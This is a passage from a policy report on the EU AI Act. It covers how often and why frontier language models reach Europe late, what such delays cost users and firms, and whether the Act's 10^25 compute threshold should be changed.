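Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal use unless it is solely for scientific research, and that work done before a model's first use, inside or outside the company, is exempt. The Code of Practice gives this reading some support, because it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and developers do this work mostly in-house. But the Code can't extend the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the Act covers internal use. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast,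 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

### What changed in August

The powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 let the AI Office compel developers to cooperate, but only over models the Act already covered. In May, the Commission could not have forced Anthropic to hand over Mythos even if the model had clearly been on the EU market. By September, it could probably have demanded access to the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, provided the conditions for an evaluation were met.

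ENISA got its access through an agreement with Anthropic for defensive use, and the AI Act gives the agency no right to a model for that purpose. The power to evaluate models comes from Article 92 and belongs to the AI Office, although The Next Web attributes the right to examine them to Article 55 and presents ENISA's access as an early example of the Act at work. Anthropic may have become more willing to agree as August approached, but the Commission has not said whether the new powers made a difference.

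American export controls could also hinder an AI Office evaluation. Under an order like the one of 12 June, Anthropic could not lawfully give the office's European staff access, because they are foreign nationals, but refusing might breach EU law. CEPS complains that the US government could cut off access overnight without Europe having any say. The Commission can take a model off the EU market but cannot make a developer release one there.

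## What 375 releases show about how often and why the EU waits

Bard, Llama 4 and Siri AI are well-known cases because Europeans got them late or never got them. Lists of such cases can't show how common delays are, because they leave out the products that arrived on time. They also mix very different products. In September 2025 Euronews listed OpenAI's video generator Sora along with Threads, a social network that Meta brought to the EU five months after its American launch. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* covers the Llama 4 models together with AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results.

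The study GovAI published at the end of June 2026 also counts releases that came on time. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States. When a model came late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

### The figures

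The EU got 89% of the releases at the same time as the United States and the other 11% late or not at all.

| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number out of 375 | 41 | 27 |
| Share of Meta's releases late or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the model ranked highest at the time | 71 days, web app only | None |
| Public releases late or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

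GovAI also gives a total of 68 delays and non-releases. That is 18% of 375, which matches neither the EU percentage nor the UK one. The total makes sense if a model that was late in both places counts twice. For example, 41 cases in the EU (10.9%) and 27 in the UK (7.2%) add up to 68. If each model counted only once, almost no model could have been late in both places, which is implausible because companies have often held products back from both. The number of different models is therefore smaller than 68, and could be as low as about 41.

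The researchers tentatively name regulation as the primary cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). In nine others, the main reason seems to have been something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three cases are in neither group, presumably because there was too little evidence.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models.

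Meta has a large influence on these results. If a quarter of the 375 releases were Meta's, the company would account for about 24 of the EU's 41 cases, and the rate for the other three developers would be only about 6%. Meta also had an unusual dispute with regulators over posts on its own social networks, so data protection may be prominent in the study partly because of Meta's business.

A simple percentage counts a three-day wait the same as an 18-month one, and a minor model the same as the best in the world. GovAI partly addresses this by checking who had access to the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The only gap it found was for the Claude 3 Opus web app in 2024.

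That check depends on a ranking that is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, for instance, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so a model that scores a point or two lower might be better. Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a 71-day wait for the best model would usually leave Europeans further behind now than it did before April 2024.

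### Fewer delays over time

Delays and non-releases generally became rarer over the eight years. GovAI offers two possible reasons. The companies changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to services built on language models.

Meta's history fits the second reason quite well, since Muse Spark was released in the EU on time, at least officially, after the dispute over training on Europeans' posts had eased.

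The absence of any late public release in early 2026 is encouraging, but five months is a short period. At the average pace of the whole data set, the four companies would have released about 20 models in that time. If each model had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late, and the chances were independent, the probability that all 20 would arrive on time is:

0.89^20 ≈ 0.10

Luck alone could therefore produce such a result about one time in ten. The companies probably released more than 20 models, since they now release them faster than in 2018. With 40 releases, the probability would fall below 1%, which would be strong evidence that the rate had dropped.

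The zero also leaves out models that developers offered only to selected organisations. GovAI names Claude Mythos and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. It bases this partly on the US government's order against Anthropic's models, which came in June and so falls outside the data.

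### Why Britain waited less

British and EU data protection laws are so similar that differences in their wording can't explain much of the difference between 11% and 7%. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower clarification of how the rules apply to training and using language models.

The delays to Bard and Meta AI support this explanation. The Irish regulator intervened before either chatbot reached the EU, and Britain got both of them months earlier. Verdict reported that Meta held its chatbot back in June 2024 even though it remained "highly confident" that its approach was lawful.

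Language could also help explain why the EU had about 14 more cases than Britain, since an assistant that works only in English is ready for British users but of limited use in most of the EU. But GovAI found only nine cases in the two places combined with a mainly non-regulatory cause, which limits how much language could matter. If all nine were in the EU, along with the three unclassified cases, the two would be almost level, with about 29 regulatory cases in the EU and 27 in Britain. That split is unlikely, because a shortage of computing capacity could affect Britain as easily as the EU.

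Market size alone would give companies more reason to release in the EU than in Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, warns that the UK's relatively small market could make companies leave if it regulates frontier AI. A company that found European data protection law too much trouble would lose less by skipping Britain than by skipping the EU. The four companies in the study put Britain ahead of the EU, which makes a difference in regulation a more likely explanation.

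Still, British users also faced many delays. While the EU and Britain were both waiting for Sora, Fortune (2025) described Britain as constrained by its own rules too.

### How well the study tests the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had delayed or prevented a release. The researchers also cautioned that enforcing the Act could create barriers in future, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

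The caution matters because the two laws had very different amounts of time to cause delays. The GDPR applied in all 96 months of the study, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten, and without the threat of fines.

Some companies seem to have used this period to release models without doing everything the Act requires. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* examined what developers disclosed about the training data of three new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duties began, and the model's system card described the data in one sentence. When enforcement started a year later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that about a third of the training summaries it expected did not exist or could not be found.

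A company that skips a required document has no reason to delay a model to prepare that document. The lack of delays before August 2026 therefore doesn't show that developers can meet the Act's duties quickly. But developers may have taken evaluation more seriously than the summaries, especially if they had signed the Code of Practice.

The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* similarly argues that the Act is unlikely to explain much of the EU's lag in AI when many of its provisions have yet to apply. It points instead to financing, energy costs and a shortage of computing power. This is a good reply to people who blame the Act for old problems, but it doesn't address what the Act will do once the Commission enforces it.

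Comparing the EU with Britain is a better test for early 2026, because the AI Act applied only in the EU. If the Act had been causing delays, the EU should have fallen behind Britain. Neither had a late public release in those five months. At least for the four companies in the study, the Act's duties without fines were not enough to keep a public model out of the EU.

A law can also affect decisions before it applies. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked the late arrival of an OpenAI feature in the EU to the AI Act, although none of the Act's duties applied yet. If companies were already being careful because of the Act, some of its effects would fall in 2024, when GovAI's researchers might have attributed them to data protection. But OpenAI had already released the feature in the EU in October, so any worry about the Act evidently didn't last.

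The clearest case since then of a delay blamed on the AI Act is Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI isn't among the four companies, so the study would have missed this case even if it had run longer. Markeviciute expects the effects of the AI Act and the DMA to appear over the coming years. She adds that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules for AI, which could become another obstacle if the EU applies them too rigidly.

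### Companies and releases outside the count

GovAI found that data protection causes most delays to language models from four developers, but this may not be true of AI products in general. Among other companies, xAI also blamed data protection for delaying Grok 3, while Apple blames the DMA for withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads. TechRound notes that China is the only other market without it on those devices at launch, for different regulatory reasons. Apple's case doesn't contradict GovAI's finding, because GovAI counted models, but a study of phone assistants might well rank the DMA first.

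Product features are hard to fit into any such count. Euronews reported that AI Overviews reached the EU nine months after the United States, and then only eight of the 27 member states. Counting it would mean deciding whether a feature available in Germany but not in Denmark had been released in the EU. Products that launch with functions missing are also hard to count. Meta's chatbot came to Europe in March 2025 without its image tools, so its launch date understates the wait for those tools.

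The causes of the delays are less certain than the dates, because outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies chose to say. CEPA, a think tank, describes an open letter from September 2024 that Meta drafted and more than 50 companies signed. The signatories told EU politicians to choose between modernising the GDPR and watching others build technologies "that Europeans will not have access to". Meta, which had the most delays in the study, was campaigning against the law it blamed for them. The Irish regulator's intervention shows that Meta did have a legal problem. A company's statement is weaker evidence when no such record exists, and unfinished work may have caused more than nine of the 68 cases.

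Using the United States as the baseline also hides some effects. If a developer delays a model everywhere to complete work that the EU requires, the model reaches Europeans and Americans on the same day and the study records no delay. The study also can't include models that companies abandoned before announcing them. The effect of European regulation on releases could therefore be larger than the 11% figure, but it could also be smaller, because some of the delays that GovAI blames on regulation may have had other causes.

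Surveys of businesses give a gloomier impression than the count. ACT | The App Association, a trade group that opposes what it calls a "regulate first, innovate later" approach, commissioned two surveys of more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States. It concluded that rules made in advance were slowing access to frontier models, but firms' answers can't establish when a model became available or why. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports from such research that a third of small European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. Those features were in the firms' own products, so a developer could have lost some of them even if every American model had arrived on time.

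## What delays and exclusions cost European users and firms

How much a late release matters depends on what people wanted to do with the model and what else they could use in the meantime. The same wait can be a nuisance for one user and a serious problem for another, so a count of late releases can't measure their effect.

### Who waits, and for how long

| Group | Delay of days | Delay of months | Permanent exclusion |
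|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Hardly noticeable | Fewer features, sometimes at the same price | Another app, or another phone |
| Firms that use AI tools | Often shorter than the firm's own approval process | Different tools in European and American offices | Another supplier |
| Developers who build on an API | A late start against rivals | A weaker product than rivals sell | A rebuild on another model |
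| Firms that run open weights | Very little | Adaptation work they may have to repeat | Another model, or legal risk |
| Security teams | A few more days with unrepaired flaws | Loss of much of their lead over attackers | Dependence on other people's repairs |

Consumers can usually switch to a rival chatbot in a minute, unless they want a feature that depends on access only one company can give, such as Siri AI on the iPhone.

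Large firms often spend weeks checking a new tool's security, contract and price, so a short delay may end before their staff could have used it. Longer delays create extra work for international companies. For example, an insurer with offices in Chicago and Warsaw would have to write two sets of instructions, and the Warsaw staff couldn't reuse what their American colleagues had built with the new tool.

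For a developer that builds on an API, the main risk is that a competitor gets access earlier. A start-up might lose a few customers during a nine-day wait, as for Grok 4.5. After a wait of several months, customers may have moved to an American product and have little reason to return. Developers can reduce the risk by writing software that works with several models, but they still have to retest it after each switch because models respond differently to the same instructions.

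Firms that run open weights are less exposed to short delays because a model they have downloaded keeps working. A licence that excludes them, like Llama's for its multimodal models, is a bigger problem. They can easily get the model files, but they would struggle to justify using them to a customer or a buyer who checks their licences.

Delays matter most to security teams. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that defenders can prepare while only closed models have the strongest hacking abilities. Once an open-weight model has them, anyone can remove its safeguards. CEPS estimates that closed models are about six months ahead. A team that gets a closed model 13 days late loses 7% of that time, and one that waits 101 days, as ENISA did for Mythos, loses 55%.

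Even so, European organisations benefit when others find and fix flaws in software they use. If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the same update as one in Boston. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* overlooks this when it says that European security agencies could not begin repairs without seeing the model's findings. The concern is more justified for software that no American partner checks, such as a European bank's own payment system. The European Central Bank called euro-area banks together to discuss the danger.

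### A ten-week wait in hours

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Suppose a European scientist could save the same amount but had to wait ten weeks, about as long as Europeans waited for the Claude 3 Opus web app. With no substitute at all, the loss would be:

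7 hours × 10 weeks = 70 hours

That is almost two working weeks. For an institute with 200 such scientists, it would be 14,000 hours.

The seven hours may be too high for a typical scientist. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that the average covers only scientists who reported a net saving. Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking saves about five and a quarter hours a week, and the ten-week loss falls to about 53 hours.

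Substitutes reduce the loss much further. The seven hours come from all the AI tools a scientist uses, while a delay usually takes away one model. If *s* is the share of the benefit that the scientist can get from other tools, the formula becomes:

Loss = 7 × 10 × (1 − *s*)

If other tools provide 90% of the benefit, the institute loses seven hours per scientist, or 1,400 in total. If they provide half, it loses 35 hours per scientist. The actual share depends on the task, and 90% is only an illustration. While Europeans waited for Claude's web app in 2024, they could use ChatGPT, or Claude 3 Opus through the API. When a developer delays an upgrade to an existing product, users can also keep using the previous version.

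Lost hours may not mean less research. Codreanu and colleagues found that as AI speeds up some tasks, the bottleneck moves to experiments and checking, and scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A biologist whose laboratory is fully booked for months loses little by having fewer new ideas in that time.

The estimate works badly when a new model can do something that older ones can't. If a security team misses a flaw that last year's model can't find, the harm depends on who finds the flaw next, which a 10% loss of productivity doesn't measure.

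### Switching, American servers and VPNs

For everyday work, the best open models are close alternatives to the best closed ones. CEPS, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard, where people vote for the answer they prefer. That ranking may understate the gap for long programming jobs, in which a slightly weaker model can make an early mistake and waste hours of work.

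Alternatives to Mythos also existed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI observed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, though with safeguards that could block some legitimate security work. heise online's *European answer to Mythos* reported that some European companies also had access to OpenAI's dedicated cybersecurity model.

A European firm can sometimes use a model in an American cloud region before it reaches a European one, but not if the developer's terms exclude customers in the EU. The firm also has to meet the GDPR's conditions for sending personal data abroad, which may be easy for a publisher summarising public documents and difficult for a hospital.

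A VPN is quicker, and some Europeans used one to try Grok 4.5. But if the developer's terms limit use to certain countries, the user is breaking the contract. The developer could close the account, and the user could lose saved work and would have a weak claim to a refund. Someone trying out a chatbot may accept that risk, but a firm can hardly build a product on an account that the developer is entitled to close, and its billing address would probably reveal its location.

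### Mistral, Chinese models and the search for another Mythos

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids these risks, because nobody can switch the model off from abroad. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (29 October 2026) reported on Mistral's Large 4. The French company said the model had advanced programming and cyber-defence abilities and could run on an organisation's own servers. A firm that hosts a model itself has to pay for hardware and maintenance staff, which may cost more than an API if it uses the model only occasionally.

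Chinese developers offer more open-weight models, and Europeans don't have to get them directly from China. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Mistral's own models.

CEPS warns that Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards. It cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that users could easily get DeepSeek R1 to ignore its safety rules. That model dates from January 2025, so the test is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models. Weak safeguards are a bigger problem for a public chatbot than for an internal tool that sorts invoices.

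Open weights may reassure firms but not regulators. Italy, for example, banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but the weights remained freely available for download, and a firm already running the model could have kept using it.

The dispute over access to Mythos made European banks look harder for alternatives. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* relayed a Bloomberg report in May that the French bank was among several European institutions helping Mistral develop a cybersecurity model. The Next Web later said that the dispute had prompted the work and that the work would continue even after ENISA got access.

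The companies themselves were vaguer. BNP Paribas (2026) announced on 26 May that it had renewed its partnership with Mistral for three years. Its statement covers document search, assistants for staff and customers, and identity checks that the bank wants to run on its own premises, but doesn't mention a cybersecurity model. The two companies had worked together since 2023, so the partnership itself was not a response to Mythos. According to heise online, they discussed AI attacks on banks at a joint press conference but announced nothing concrete on cybersecurity. The bank's head of IT, Marc Camus, told reporters not to forget that "there are other models from other firms that exist".

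Retail Banker International noted in May that nobody yet knew how Mistral's model would compare with Mythos. In September Mistral opened an office in Munich and pitched German banks on AI with no overseas "kill switch", but it announced no product for them, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Mistral eröffnet Hub in München* (2026). Mistral released Large 4 a month later. The model may have come partly out of the work with the banks, though its cyber-defence abilities alone don't show that. BNP Paribas describes its approach as "multi-model", so it is not committing to a single model.

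### Models without European data processing

Some firms can't use a model even when the developer sells it to them, because they must keep their data in Europe. The GDPR allows transfers abroad under certain conditions, but a bank's own policy or its contracts with customers may be stricter. Such a firm has to check where the provider stores its files and conversations and where the chips that process them are, because a provider may offer European storage without European processing.

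Reports can easily confuse a gap on one platform with exclusion from Europe, as one did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI placed the model on the EU market on 3 September, its launch date, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 23 November, the data controls page for OpenAI's API listed Astra among the models that approved customers could use with both storage and processing in Europe. These documents contradict The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), which claimed that the model had no European data option and that Europe "doesn't get it at all".

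The November page doesn't prove that OpenAI offered this at launch. But an independent web page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), already listed the EU among OpenAI's data regions for the model. That page was last checked on 8 September, the day before The AI Downside published its article.

The mistake probably began with Microsoft's cloud. In its launch announcement, Microsoft offered Astra with processing either worldwide or in the United States only. European customers could still have kept their stored data in Europe, since Microsoft states that stored data stay in the chosen part of the world whatever the processing option. By November, the reseller EUrouter's list *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)* included Astra with processing inside the EU. Microsoft's platform therefore lacked EU processing for Astra for less than three months. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026)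 reported that OpenAI began with selected customers, so most Americans also had to wait at first.

According to OpenAI, customers who choose European processing can't use Astra's fast mode, as The AI Downside said. They also need OpenAI's approval and pay 10% more, which raises the price of a million output tokens from $50 to $55. An American customer who requires processing in the United States pays the surcharge too, but a firm with no location requirement can avoid it.

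ChatGPT offers European processing only to eligible business and education customers, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. It doesn't cover features that OpenAI is still testing, and OpenAI disables unsupported features for customers who use it. A company in Berlin that chooses European processing may therefore get a new feature later than a freelancer in the same city.

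European firms had more trouble with Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. When Microsoft made Claude generally available there in mid-2026, customers could send their requests to an address in Sweden, but the processing could take place anywhere. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Claude on Foundry for this reason. The headline's claim that European enterprises "cannot deploy it" is true only of those with strict rules on data location. Even they may be able to use Claude through Amazon or Google, for which Anthropic does provide guidance on keeping data in a region, but a firm that has already committed its budget to Microsoft would need another contract and security review.

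Such gaps do not occur with every release. In April 2026, a customer asked when two small OpenAI models would get the EU processing that Microsoft had announced in March (Bagatka, 2026, *Availability timeline for GPT-5.4-mini / GPT-5.4-nano*). A few months later, Microsoft offered regional processing for GPT-5.6 from the first day.

American providers also remain subject to US law when their servers are in Europe. InfoQ notes that the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, applies to Anthropic. A US export order could cut off access to a model running in Frankfurt.

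### What Europeans may gain by waiting

People who get a model late may avoid its early faults. A European firm that first got Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, for instance, would have avoided the disruption of the model's withdrawal in June. But a delay gives little protection against misuse, because a criminal elsewhere can use the model to attack a European hospital. Earlier use abroad may also leave some faults undiscovered, since American users are unlikely to find the mistakes a chatbot makes in Finnish.

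Data protection has brought more tangible gains, such as the extra information and controls that Google gave Bard's users. Google might have made these changes without delaying Bard's release if it had sent the Irish regulator its impact assessment earlier. The value of these changes is hard to compare with hours of lost work, since many people never open a privacy setting, while others care a great deal about privacy. Despite its complaints, The AI Downside concedes that a European data option that leaked data abroad would be far worse than none.

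The AI Act may also push developers to test and document their models. SpaceXAI's model card for Grok 4.5 is dated the day of the EU release, and Americans can read it too. If European duties prompted the card, people everywhere benefited, though only Europeans had to wait for the model. A developer that finished the same work before launching anywhere would give Europeans the benefit without making them wait longer than others.

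### Adoption, investment and competitiveness

Warnings about the wider economy often come without figures. After the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, Proton, which sells European alternatives to American office software, wrote that European businesses "are being left behind", but it gave no data on adoption, sales or productivity. The general release came 13 days after the limited one, too short a delay to show much effect on a whole economy.

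In a sample of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, Codreanu and colleagues found that scientific use was concentrated in certain countries and rose with the size of a country's scientific workforce. The number of potential users therefore matters, but this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of a late release. The survey behind the seven-hour figure doesn't either, because it covered only scientists in the United States and Britain.

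Surveys of European firms give more direct evidence of these costs, but the answers combine the effects of many rules and don't show how much business a firm lost because a particular model was released late.

Exclusion could send customers to European suppliers, though some of those customers would consider the product second best. The evidence for this is thin too. Retail Banker International reports that investors valued Mistral at €12 billion in September 2025, after a funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. That was seven months before Mythos, so the dispute over access to it can't explain the investment.

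A comparison of Norway and Sweden would be more informative, because Meta's licence barred Swedish firms, but not Norwegian ones, from using its multimodal Llama models. If Norwegian start-ups used those models widely and grew faster than similar Swedish ones, the exclusion probably hurt Swedish firms. If the Norwegian start-ups mostly chose other models, Swedish firms lost little.

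## Whether the compute threshold should be raised, replaced or kept

The French and German governments want a threshold higher than 10^25, which would cover fewer models. Some safety researchers also criticize the current threshold, but they worry more about capable models that stay below it.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. A regulator that wants developers to test certain models before release has to specify which ones while they are still unfinished. Nobody can test a model's abilities or count its users at that point, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute the training will use.

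Another study called *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers have reliable figures for training compute between a few days and two weeks before the main training run, which typically lasts two to six months. A developer therefore has months to prepare the evaluations that the threshold requires. A rule that applied only once the model was finished would leave much less time before the release.

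Compute is also hard to dispute. A cloud company can check how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without learning how the model works. Compute estimates based on hardware and those based on a model's architecture usually agree to within a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. That is accurate enough to tell whether a model is over the threshold if it is far above it, but not if it is close.

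Compute is linked to capability by scaling laws, which describe how models' prediction errors shrink in a regular pattern as training compute grows. A developer can stay below the threshold by using less compute, but normally gets a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so most small developers fall below the threshold. More of them could reach it as chips get cheaper, unless it is raised.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. A compute threshold can still help identify which models to test, much as doctors invite people over 50 for cancer screening without assuming they are ill. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and a model's safeguards should depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act mostly works like this.

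They disagreed with the EU about what to count, and in 2024 wanted to include only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. A year later Heim co-wrote the study with Erben, which recommends counting all compute that directly updates the parameters of the released model. By then developers were getting more of a model's ability from later stages of training. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

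### What the count misses

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer used 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. As methods improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable, and some may eventually match models that once seemed to need special supervision.

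*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to save training compute, including fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model and distillation. The European Commission's guidelines already count the first two, but for distillation they exclude the compute used to train the parent model.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the original model's compute counts towards a distilled model's total, but this refers to the lower threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

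Developers can also use more compute when a model runs. They can let it work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or have it produce a hundred answers and select the best. It may then solve harder problems, although its training compute stays the same. Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the threshold but adjust the training compute count to reflect such gains. Regulators would need agreed rates for converting the gains into training compute, and the existing estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

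Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, warns that the threshold encourages developers to stay below it without making their models less dangerous. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects to relying on any single number, because the AI Act was originally meant to be neutral between technologies.

None of these objections is a reason to raise the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of capability. If the aim is instead to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold has to rise as the compute used to train them grows.

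The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second aim better, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. That may not satisfy someone worried about biological weapons, since a model that could help make one in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if better models exist by then. Heim and Koessler reply that society may adapt in the meantime, for example by building stronger defences, but nobody can assume that it will.

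### ESM3, a biology model below the threshold

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to screen thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3's developer should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation, not experiments. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory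 and considerable skill.

Qureshi and colleagues give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold. They attribute this to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and mention 771 billion training tokens. The usual formula gives a much lower total:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

Their figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an API with safety filters. They worry most about the smallest version, the one anyone can download. Its training compute appears to be below even the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

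The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, and Annex XIII of the Act includes biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, these normally generate language, or images or video from text, while ESM3 works with proteins. Lowering the threshold would not remove the restriction to general-purpose models.

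Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could revise its guidelines to include models that do many different tasks within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on products with both civilian and military uses.

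They prefer a designation and new guidelines, both of which the Commission could issue without new legislation. These measures would not bring any model to Europe sooner. EvolutionaryScale might close its API to Europeans to avoid the duties, while copies of the smallest version would remain in circulation.

### How each option would affect EU releases

| Change | Models that would leave the tier | Models that would enter | Likely effect on EU release dates |
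|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Older and mid-sized models | None | Little change for the largest new models |
| Replace compute with capability tests | Large models that have fallen behind | Efficient models near the frontier | Possibly later |
| Add reach as a criterion | None | Widely used models of any size | No delay to a first release |
| Make rebuttal easier | Models above the threshold but well behind the frontier | None | Sooner only if the Commission decides quickly |
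| Designate more models individually | None | Models the Commission selects | Little effect on a first release |

### Raising the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations so that the AI Office can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the present threshold covers many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26 operations, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B would leave the tier, according to Epoch AI's estimates, while Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would stay. Muse Spark Open would very probably leave too, since Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach the new threshold.

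Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would have shortened few of the well-known European delays. GovAI blames most delays on data protection law, and the Llama models that Meta withheld were probably or certainly below the current threshold of 10^25. Grok 4.5 is the release most likely to have been delayed by the threshold, but SpaceXAI probably used more than 10^26 operations to train it, since Grok-3 was already well above that. Mistral would have less work to do, but as a French company it has little reason to delay its European releases.

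A higher threshold could make more difference to models released before August 2025, which don't have to comply until August 2027. If an old model earns little in the EU, its developer may find it cheaper to withdraw the model than to evaluate it.

The AI Office's limited staff is another argument for a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. That is about one person for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, or roughly two to four each if a higher threshold covered only 10 to 20 models. The workload is also hard to predict. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. But a long list is less of a problem than it appears, because developers do most of the testing themselves and the AI Office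 can choose which models to examine.

The bigger weakness of 10^26 is that it would soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues put the growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year. For the threshold to be as close to the frontier in December 2026 as it was in December 2023, it would have to be between:

10^25 × 4^3 ≈ 6 × 10^26 and 10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, but under EU procedure the next review could begin before the last change had taken effect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object to a change, and either can extend that to six.

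An automatic rule would be faster. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half the fixed figure they recommend. Developers would find it hard to plan around such a rule, because a competitor's announcement could change their duties. A large company could also announce a huge run partly to remove its own smaller models from the tier.

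### Capability tests and reach

Capability tests measure what the Act is meant to identify more closely than compute does. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of many benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. A distilled or efficiently trained model that scored well would enter the mandatory evaluation tier despite its low compute, and an old model such as GPT-4 would probably leave it.

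Capability tests can't be run until training is well advanced. A developer might learn only weeks before a launch that it needs outside evaluators and a Model Report, and then hold the model back from the EU. It could also choose benchmarks or test conditions that make its model look weaker. Heim and Koessler therefore see capability tests as a useful addition to compute as a first filter, but not as a replacement for it.

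They have a similar reservation about "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better training methods. If new methods halve the compute needed for a given capability, 10^25 operations using them count as 2 × 10^25. The adjusted count would track capability more closely, but measuring the improvement at the frontier could require extremely expensive training runs.

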